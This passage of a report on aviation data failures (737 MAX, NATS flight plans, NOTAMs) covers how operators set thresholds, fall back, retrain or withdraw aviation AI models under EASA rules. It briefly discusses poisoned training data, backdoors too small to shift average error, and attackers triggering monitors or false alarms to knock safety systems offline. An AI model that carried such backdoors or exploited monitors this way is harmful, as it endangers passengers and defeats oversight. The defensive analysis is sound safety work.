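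Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on what to do if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. That analysis became public a year later.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Over the next three days, regulators grounded the aircraft at different times and for different reasons:

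| Date | Regulator | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, with some similarities |
| 12 March | EASA | It could not exclude a common cause and acted as a precaution |
| 13 March | Canada | Satellite tracking showed a flight path similar to that of the Lion Air aircraft |
| 13 March | United States | Improved satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents |

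On 12 March, the FAA still said it had found no basis for a grounding. China and EASA considered an unexplained similarity between the accidents enough reason to ground the aircraft, while the FAA wanted evidence that the accidents were connected. The FAA's standard made it less likely to ground a safe aircraft. But another day of flying exposed passengers to a known hazard that may have just killed 157 people, and the FAA's analysis had already judged the fault serious. China's and EASA's earlier decisions look better justified, even on what regulators knew at the time.

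The satellite evidence came from ADS-B broadcasts that Aireon collected. The broadcasts were useful because the aircraft's position and altitude data were sound, even though its angle-of-attack data were false.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and EASA followed in January 2021. Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and stay off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. With only two readings, software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right, so switching off is safer than choosing one. MCAS now also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it. The FAA required new pilot training, and airlines had to test each aircraft's sensors and fly it without passengers before returning it to service.

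The two crashes killed 346 people. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the financial cost at more than $18 billion.

### Comparing the four failures

| Case | Did the backup share the fault? | Did the system stop? | How long did diagnosis take? | What was required before return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans | Yes, it ran the same software on the same plan | Yes, within 20 seconds | Nearly 4.5 hours to isolate the plan | Test plans and accuracy checks |
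| US NOTAMs | Apparently, because synchronisation could spread bad data | No, it became unreliable | Overnight to repair the service, eight more days to announce the cause | Rebuilt databases and testing |
| Airbus A320 | The second computer could have the same weakness, but radiation would rarely corrupt both at once | No, the aircraft briefly pitched down | 29 days from the incident to the directive | Earlier software or different hardware |
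| Boeing 737 MAX | No, but MCAS did not use the second sensor | No, MCAS kept pushing the nose down | Days to suspect the sensor, a year to complete the Lion Air report | New software, training and checks on each aircraft |

Duplicate equipment protects well against random faults that affect one unit at a time. It gave no protection in the UK failure because the flight plan would stop any processor running the same program. Two copies of an AI model would likewise make the same mistake on the same input. Models with different designs could still share a fault if their developers trained them on the same archive.

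A backup that runs different software is expensive, however. NATS has such backups for its most critical functions, such as radar and radio, but said the cost of developing and approving a second program was the main obstacle to using them more widely. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that had one for flight plans. A cheaper fallback is often a simpler method that needs fewer inputs, such as manual entry for NATS or manual flying for a 737 pilot.

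Whether a system should stop depends on its fallback. NATS could safely stop processing because controllers had stored data and could reduce traffic before the data ran out. MCAS could also have stopped safely because pilots could fly the aircraft without it. When an elevator computer stops, however, another computer has to take over at once.

The UK and NOTAM failures also show that engineers can restore a service without fully explaining what went wrong. They isolated one flight plan in the UK and rebuilt a set of databases in the NOTAM failure. Similar fixes would work for an AI system if the problem were in its live data, but not if the model had learned from bad training data.

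### Suspensions of aviation AI tools

There appears to be no well-known public case from 2024 to 2026 in which an airline, air traffic provider or regulator suspended or restricted an aviation AI tool because of its data. The closest event is the US ground stop of November 2026, but no public evidence links it to the data SMART uses.

This is weak evidence that no such suspension has taken place. An airline could stop using a maintenance model and return to fixed inspection intervals without cancelling a flight or telling anyone outside the company. Even its own staff might describe the change as a software update.

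If an AI tool fails, investigators will need more than an error log. In 2024, NATS found the missing check by running the old program on the flight plan that had stopped the new one. An equivalent test for an AI model would require the old and new weights, the tables that scale and convert the inputs, and the exact data the model received. Without them, investigators might know that a prediction was wrong but not whether the cause was the training data, the live data or the transfer of the model into service.

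### From individual cases to rates

Case reports are good evidence of how a failure happened and why people made the decisions they did. They can reveal weaknesses that an experiment would probably miss, such as an engineer stuck in traffic or a flight plan in a forgotten queue. But investigators choose cases because of their consequences, so the reports can't show how often bad data cause failures.

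A study based only on public reports would miss most of the technical problems at NATS, because they have no effect that passengers or airlines can see. NATS operates about 270 systems and deals with technical problems every day, but only two events in the first ten months of 2023 caused engineering delays, and one of those received an independent public review.

Even internal records omit faults that nobody notices. The check for nonsensical routes had been missing from the UK software for about two years before the failure, and NATS learned that it was missing only ten months after the failure. If the confusion between two waypoints had produced a wrong but believable route, the software might have passed it to controllers without raising an alarm.

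## How organisations decide to stop relying on a model

It is better for an organisation to set limits on a model's errors before the model enters service than to argue about them after something has gone wrong, because staff who have come to depend on a model have a reason to explain away its bad results.

### Thresholds set in advance

Under Objective SA-02 of the Concept Paper, the applicant identifies which data to record while the model is in service. EASA wants these records to reveal incidents, gradual declines in performance, and whether the design assumptions still hold, such as live inputs staying within the operational design domain (ODD). The applicant also has to protect the integrity of the records, since anyone who can edit them can hide a fault.

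Under Objective SA-03, the applicant chooses the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. EASA supplies no numbers. For example, the metric might be the model's average error over an evaluation period of a week or a month. The target would be the error its developers expect, and the threshold would be the error at which someone must act. For aircraft, EASA suggests handling these evaluations like candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are periodic checks that a system's safety analysis relies on. For other domains, it says specific guidance still has to be developed.

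The values below are invented, but they would be plausible for EUROCONTROL's climb-rate model, whose fallback is the older BADA calculation.

| Recorded data | Target | Threshold | Evaluation period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual climb rates, all flights | Average error at least 4% smaller than BADA's | Average error no smaller than BADA's | One week | Use BADA for all flights |
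| Predicted minus actual climb rate, by aircraft type and departure airport | Average close to zero | Average more than 100 ft/min too high or too low | One month | Investigate, and use BADA for that group |
| Aircraft types and airlines in flight plans | Under 0.5% of flights have a type or airline missing from the training data | 2% | One day | Use BADA for those flights and plan retraining |
| Results of the checks on the model's output | Under 0.1% of predictions rejected | 1% | One hour | Use BADA for all flights |

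The neural network beat BADA by only 4.6 to 6.1 per cent in EUROCONTROL's tests, so a small drop in its performance would erase that advantage. If it does no better than BADA for a week, there is no reason to accept the extra risk of using it.

The threshold of 100 ft/min for each group is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. If errors on single flights have a standard deviation of 500 ft/min, the average over 400 flights has a standard error of 500/√400 = 25 ft/min, so the threshold is four standard errors from zero. Testing 500 such groups every month would produce about one false alarm every two and a half years. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because flights on the same day share the same weather. Poisoned data that raised a group's predictions by 300 ft/min would be easy to see, but a backdoor that affected one flight in the group by the same amount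 would move the average by less than 1 ft/min.

These checks also depend on learning the right answer later. EUROCONTROL can compare a predicted climb with the actual one within the hour. But if mechanics replace a pump because a maintenance model predicted it would fail, nobody finds out how long the pump would have lasted.

### Seven responses

The following scale runs from mild to severe. The times are rough estimates for a ground system such as the climb-rate model.

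| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who can order it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a source | It disagrees with an independent source, or its signatures fail | Data supplier or operator | Minutes |
| Narrow the ODD | Errors occur mainly at one airport, in one region or with one aircraft type | Operator and developer, plus the authority if the approval defines the ODD | Hours, or weeks if it needs approval |
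| Require human confirmation | There is reasonable doubt about the outputs, and users can check them independently | Operator | Minutes, if there are enough staff |
| Switch to the fallback | The model crosses a threshold, or a fault may affect any flight | Runtime monitor or shift supervisor | Seconds to minutes |
| Roll back | The fault arrived with a new version, and the older one still suits current traffic | Operator and developer | Minutes to days |
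| Retrain | The training data contain bad records, or drift has lasted | Developer | Weeks to months |
| Withdraw | Nobody can obtain sound data or show that a repair works | Operator, developer or authority | Minutes to stop use, longer to end an approval |

An operator does not have to work through the scale in order. Switching to the fallback is often the fastest step, and staff can then check whether a milder restriction would be enough.

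Narrowing the ODD works only if software can detect when an input is outside it. EASA notes that this can be fairly simple for tables of data but much harder for images. The climb-rate software could check each flight against a list of excluded aircraft types, whereas a landing system with a ban on low sun would first have to detect low sun.

Human confirmation offers limited protection against wrong predictions. A controller who sees a predicted climb rate of 2,300 ft/min usually cannot tell that the correct figure is 2,000 until the aircraft climbs.

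### Tracing every affected model

If a live feed contains bad data, the operator can cut the feed and then review the decisions people made while it was wrong. If a developer finds that old training data were compromised, the fault may be in several models, and someone has to trace them all, including any the developer no longer maintains.

Suppose a receiver stored false positions from March to June, and the developer discovers this in November:

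| Model | How the developer made it | Effect of the false positions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained in February | None | Consider it for a rollback |
| B | Trained from scratch in July on the whole archive | The model learned from them | Stop using it and retrain |
| C | Trained further in September, starting from B, on sound data | It inherited them through B's weights | Stop using it and retrain from scratch |
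| D | Trained from scratch in October on radar data, but tested on records from the July archive | Its weights are sound, but its test score is unreliable | Test it again on sound data |

Rolling back from C to B would not help. NSA and its partners warn that when inaccurate data compromises a model, it can also compromise any later model built on it, and they advise organisations to track the training data behind each model's lineage. The developer should also check the runtime monitors, because it may have used the same records to set their thresholds.

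According to EASA's *Who can approve an extension of the compliance time for an AD?*, an airworthiness directive on an unsafe part applies to every aircraft that could carry the part, because somebody might install it later. A developer could likewise restrict every model that might have used the bad records until its documents show that it did not, and block those records from future training.

This requires good archives. Under the record-keeping rules in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, design organisations must retain the data needed to keep an aircraft safe, and the guidance extends this to the product's whole operational life. These data include drawings, test reports and evidence of compliance. The guidance does not mention training data, although its list is not exhaustive. A developer that kept only a model's weights could not tell which records the model was trained on.

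### A worked decision

Suppose that using the fallback for a day costs 1 unit in delays, and relying on a compromised model for a day costs 50. If the chance of compromise is *p*, relying on the model costs 50*p* on average. Stopping pays when

$$50p > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.02$$

The chances below come from the earlier calculation of what an alarm is worth, which assumed that one batch in 10,000 is compromised.

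| Evidence | Chance of compromise | Average cost of relying on the model | Cost of the fallback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | About 1% | 0.5 | 1 | Investigate |
| Two alarms from checks that share a tenth of their false alarms | About 8% | 4 | 1 | Stop |
| Two alarms from independent checks | About 50% | 25 | 1 | Stop |

After one alarm, a second independent check is worth running if it adds less than about 0.47 units of loss, including any harm while staff wait for the result. Relying on the model without this check leads to an average loss of 0.49 units. With the check, there is about a 2 per cent chance that it also raises an alarm and staff stop relying on the model, which leads to a loss of 1 unit. There is also a very small chance that the check misses a real compromise. Together, these outcomes give an average loss of about 0.025 units, before counting the loss from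 the check itself.

A partial restriction, such as requiring human confirmation, can also be worthwhile at this stage. If confirmation results in a loss of 0.1 units and prevents half the harm, it is justified once the chance of compromise exceeds 0.4 per cent. One alarm is enough to justify it, provided users can catch half the errors.

The decision depends heavily on the assumed share of batches that are compromised. If that share is only one in a million, the chance that a batch is compromised after two independent alarms is about 1 per cent, and stopping is no longer the better choice. Nobody knows how often batches are poisoned, so an organisation should repeat the calculation with several values. If the decision changes within the plausible range, gathering more evidence about the data is more useful than estimating the consequences of stopping or continuing more precisely.

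The fallback may add risk of its own, perhaps because controllers have more to do. If it causes a loss of 1 unit from delays and 9 from added risk, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault, *p*, is above 20 per cent. The fallback might also share the fault. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it does, and it adds no other risk, its average loss is 1 + 0.3 × 50*p*, and the threshold rises from 2 to about 3 per cent. If it is certain to share the fault, switching to it has no benefit.

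### When failure could be catastrophic

Comparing average losses is reasonable for delays but not for crashes. If a wrong output could cause a loss a million times larger than stopping would, stopping would be the better choice whenever the chance of compromise exceeded one in a million, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. An average can also make a high risk to one flight look acceptable because the exposure is brief.

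In its guidance on correcting defects, EASA says that comparing the cost of an action with the cost of a catastrophe times its probability can be useful, but only among options that respect its risk limits. For large aeroplanes, the target is at most one catastrophe from technical causes in ten million flight hours. EASA reserves a quarter of this risk for defects that emerge in service, and assumes ten such defects over an aircraft's life of 60,000 hours. Each defect can therefore use up

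$$\frac{1}{4} \times 10^{-7} \times 60{,}000 \div 10 = 1.5 \times 10^{-4}$$

or a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per aircraft. Dividing this by the hourly risk from the defect gives the average time allowed for the repair:

| Added risk of catastrophe per flight hour | Average time to correct the defect |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 flight hours, or about 6 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 flight hours, or about 3 weeks |
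| More than 2 in 1 million | Ground the aircraft, except for specially authorised flights |

The chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the repairs must also not exceed 10 per cent, which shortens the time allowed for repairs in fleets of more than about 670 aircraft. With 6,000 aircraft and an added risk of one in a million per hour, each aircraft could fly for only about 17 hours on average before its repair.

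It is unclear how engineers should apply these figures to a model that may be compromised. Suppose a compromised landing model would cause one catastrophe in 100,000 hours and, after a single alarm, engineers put the chance of compromise at 1 per cent. Multiplying the rate by that chance gives one catastrophe in ten million hours, which would allow six months. If engineers instead assume that the model is compromised, the risk is five times the level at which aircraft are grounded. EASA asks for "reasonably cautious assumptions". Multiplying seems too lenient because every aircraft carries the same model, so a compromise would expose the whole fleet.

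The choice may matter less than it appears, because an airline can usually disable a landing aid without grounding the aircraft. EASA also says nobody should use the method to avoid a quicker correction that would not cause high expense or disruption. The agency does not accept machine learning where a failure could be catastrophic, so the calculation would matter mainly if the original safety assessment had underestimated what the model could do.

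### The legal path

Under point 21.A.3A of Part 21, the EU rules for aircraft design and production, the holder of a design approval must collect, investigate and analyse reports of failures and other occurrences. If it identifies a possible unsafe condition, it must report it to EASA as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, barring exceptional circumstances. In its guidance, EASA then allows the holder 30 days to provide its latest view on whether the condition is unsafe, its first findings and its planned measures, and encourages a complete analysis within three months.

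The 72 hours start when the company identifies the possible unsafe condition, which may be long after bad data first reached the model. A company with poor monitoring might never identify the condition, in which case the 72 hours would never start.

EASA then determines whether an unsafe condition exists, which requires factual evidence from service experience, analysis or tests. The evidence might show that an event could cause deaths or greatly reduce safety margins more often than the certification rules allow. Tests in which a model repeatedly misplaced the runway might be enough, but one statistical alarm probably would not. For aircraft systems, EASA assumes that a condition is unsafe if nobody can show that the system still meets its safety objectives for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A model can also be unsafe even if it complies with every airworthiness requirement.

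Under point 21.A.3B, EASA must issue an airworthiness directive if an unsafe condition results from a deficiency in the aircraft or its equipment and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. An unsafe condition caused by a model would usually meet this test if other aircraft carry identical copies. The approval holder proposes a correction, and the directive states the required action, the affected aircraft and the deadline.

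According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directives*, a directive from a non-EU country responsible for an aircraft's design applies directly in EASA member states unless EASA decides otherwise. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority decides for itself under its *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives*. The same model could therefore be restricted in one place and in normal use in another, at least for a time.

A directive requires action on an aircraft, so EASA could not use one to switch off a climb-rate model on the ground. Instead, air traffic providers must specify monitoring criteria when they change a system. Providers that control traffic must use these criteria to demonstrate that the service still meets its safety criteria, while others, such as data suppliers, must demonstrate that the system still behaves only as specified. A poisoned model could pass that narrower test if the specification limited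 only its average error, so the specification should also set error limits for individual airports and aircraft types.

If staff suspect an attack, the duties under Part-IS also apply. The organisation must detect, contain and recover from information-security incidents, and report those that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Drift or a broken sensor would normally belong only in the safety reports. In the first hours, staff may not know whether the cause is an attacker or a fault, so they should prepare both reports from the same evidence rather than hold back the security report until someone proves intent.

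### How pilots respond to false alarms

The best experimental evidence on switching off a suspect system comes from Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*. They recruited 30 airline pilots with current or recent qualifications on the Airbus A320 and had each fly the same half-hour route four times in a simulator. The first flight was for practice. In each of the others, the researchers attacked one conventional safety system:

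| System | False information | First response | Partial restriction | Gave up the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning | A "pull up" alarm just before landing | 20 of 30 abandoned the landing | None | 12 |
| Collision avoidance | Commands to avoid aircraft that did not exist | 29 of 30 obeyed while the system was fully on | 15 kept traffic alerts but turned off the commands | 11 |
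| Instrument landing | A descent path that led too far along the runway | 26 of 30 abandoned the approach | 8 kept only the left–right guidance | 11 |

Pilots gave up the attacked system in 34 of 90 cases. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported the same rate, 38 per cent.

In the collision-avoidance results, pilots trusted the system too much at first and then lost trust in it. Those who turned off its commands had first received an average of 4.5 false ones, which involved steep climbs and descents. Afterwards, 22 of the 30 pilots said they would not trust the system later in the flight. An attacker could therefore disable a safety system without tampering with it, by causing enough false alarms that the crew switches it off.

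These percentages are rough. Twelve of 30 pilots is 40 per cent, but the true share could be anywhere from about 23 to 59 per cent. The pilots flew alone, whereas a second pilot might have questioned a decision or taken over some of the work. They also used desktop equipment, knew the study was about cyber attacks and all faced the three attacks in the same order. The study included no genuine alarms, so it does not show how many real dangers a crew would miss after switching a system off.

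A poisoned model would also fail less noticeably than these systems, perhaps by giving a believable but wrong climb rate with no alarm. The study is therefore better evidence of how crews treat a noisy runtime monitor than of whether they would notice a wrong prediction.

More recent guidance describes the problem but does not include measurements of it. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. Under the Concept Paper, reliance becomes over-reliance when the user can no longer oversee the system, and tests of this are required. A useful test would give controllers some wrong predictions among many correct ones, and count how many wrong ones they accept and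 how many correct ones they reject.

### Should the model disconnect automatically?

Disconnecting a model automatically is faster than leaving it to a person and does not depend on someone noticing the fault. Some decisions, such as rejecting a false runway position seconds before touchdown, leave no time for discussion. A person may also be unable to step in during the remote or unattended operations that EASA's draft guidance covers.

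People can use information that the monitor lacks. Of the 10 pilots who landed despite the false ground alarm, seven had recognised it as spurious, and five said the good weather helped. An attacker could also exploit automatic disconnection by sending a signal that triggers the monitor everywhere, which could remove the model from an entire fleet or region at once. Even without an attacker, the landing monitor described earlier, with its 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would disconnect the model within seconds.

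In most cases, the decision should depend on how good the fallback is. EUROCONTROL's software can replace a suspicious climb rate with BADA's, so automatic switching is sensible there because a false alarm only slightly reduces accuracy. If disconnecting the model would force controllers to cut traffic by half, a supervisor should decide, unless the danger is too immediate. In either case, a person should decide when to reconnect the model, because software that reconnects it as soon as the inputs look normal could switch back and forth during an intermittent attack.

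### Should an organisation stop before it has a diagnosis?

The argument for waiting is that precautions can also do harm. EASA's guidance says the agency should consider the penalties of curtailing or grounding air services. If an airline repeatedly withdraws a model and finds nothing wrong, its staff may start to ignore the alarms. Withdrawal can also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the model no longer produces the predictions that would reveal it.

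However, diagnosing the fault may take months, or be impossible if the developer did not keep the training data. The 737 MAX decisions showed the danger of requiring a proven connection between accidents, and EASA acted on the A320 while the computer fault was still only a possible cause. An organisation can also preserve evidence by running a suspected model in shadow mode, in which the model keeps making predictions but nobody acts on them.

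EASA's advice on investigations supports separating the two decisions. The agency warns that rushing an analysis to meet the three-month goal may harm safety. Investigators can take the time they need if the organisation has already restricted the model. It is therefore better to withdraw the model early when the fallback is safe and affordable. When the fallback is dangerous, it is better to restrict the model to cases that people can check and to demand stronger evidence before removing it.

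### What must be shown before reliance resumes

After a fault in a live feed, the operator should show that the feed agrees with an independent source, including under the conditions in which it failed. The operator should also replay the inputs that exposed the fault and confirm that the software now rejects them or handles them correctly.

After a fault in training data, the developer needs to show where the replacement data came from and that the new model was not built from a compromised one. Experiments on repairing backdoored models give little reason to trust further training alone, so retraining from scratch is safer. NSA and its partners say verification and validation are necessary each time new data is added to a model. The test data must come from outside the suspect archive.

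The model should then run in shadow mode. For AI systems used in training pilots and other staff, EASA wants a period of overlap when the system enters service, to validate its performance, and the same precaution suits a return to service. As with the false-alarm tests described earlier, an operator needs about 3,000 independent flights without a serious error to show that the rate of serious errors is probably below one in 1,000. EUROCONTROL's whole network handles that many flights in less than three hours. If the fault affected only one aircraft type at an airport with 20 departures of that type a day, collecting 3,000 flights would take 150 days.

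An operator can shorten the wait by bringing a model back into use in stages. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposed rules encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Flow managers, who plan hours ahead, could start using the climb-rate model again first, and controllers could follow later.

For an aircraft under Part 21, the closing report to EASA should give the causes, the corrective and preventive action, and the company's final position on whether an unsafe condition exists. If the company designed the product, the report should also include a risk assessment showing that the aircraft can operate safely with the correction. If the cause is still unknown, the company has to show that the new model does not depend on any of the suspected causes, which may mean replacing all of the data, the supplier and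 the training program.

The organisation also has to change the monitoring that let the fault through. If false climb rates went unnoticed for three weeks because staff compared predictions with actual climbs only once a month, the organisation should shorten the interval between comparisons before reconnecting the model.
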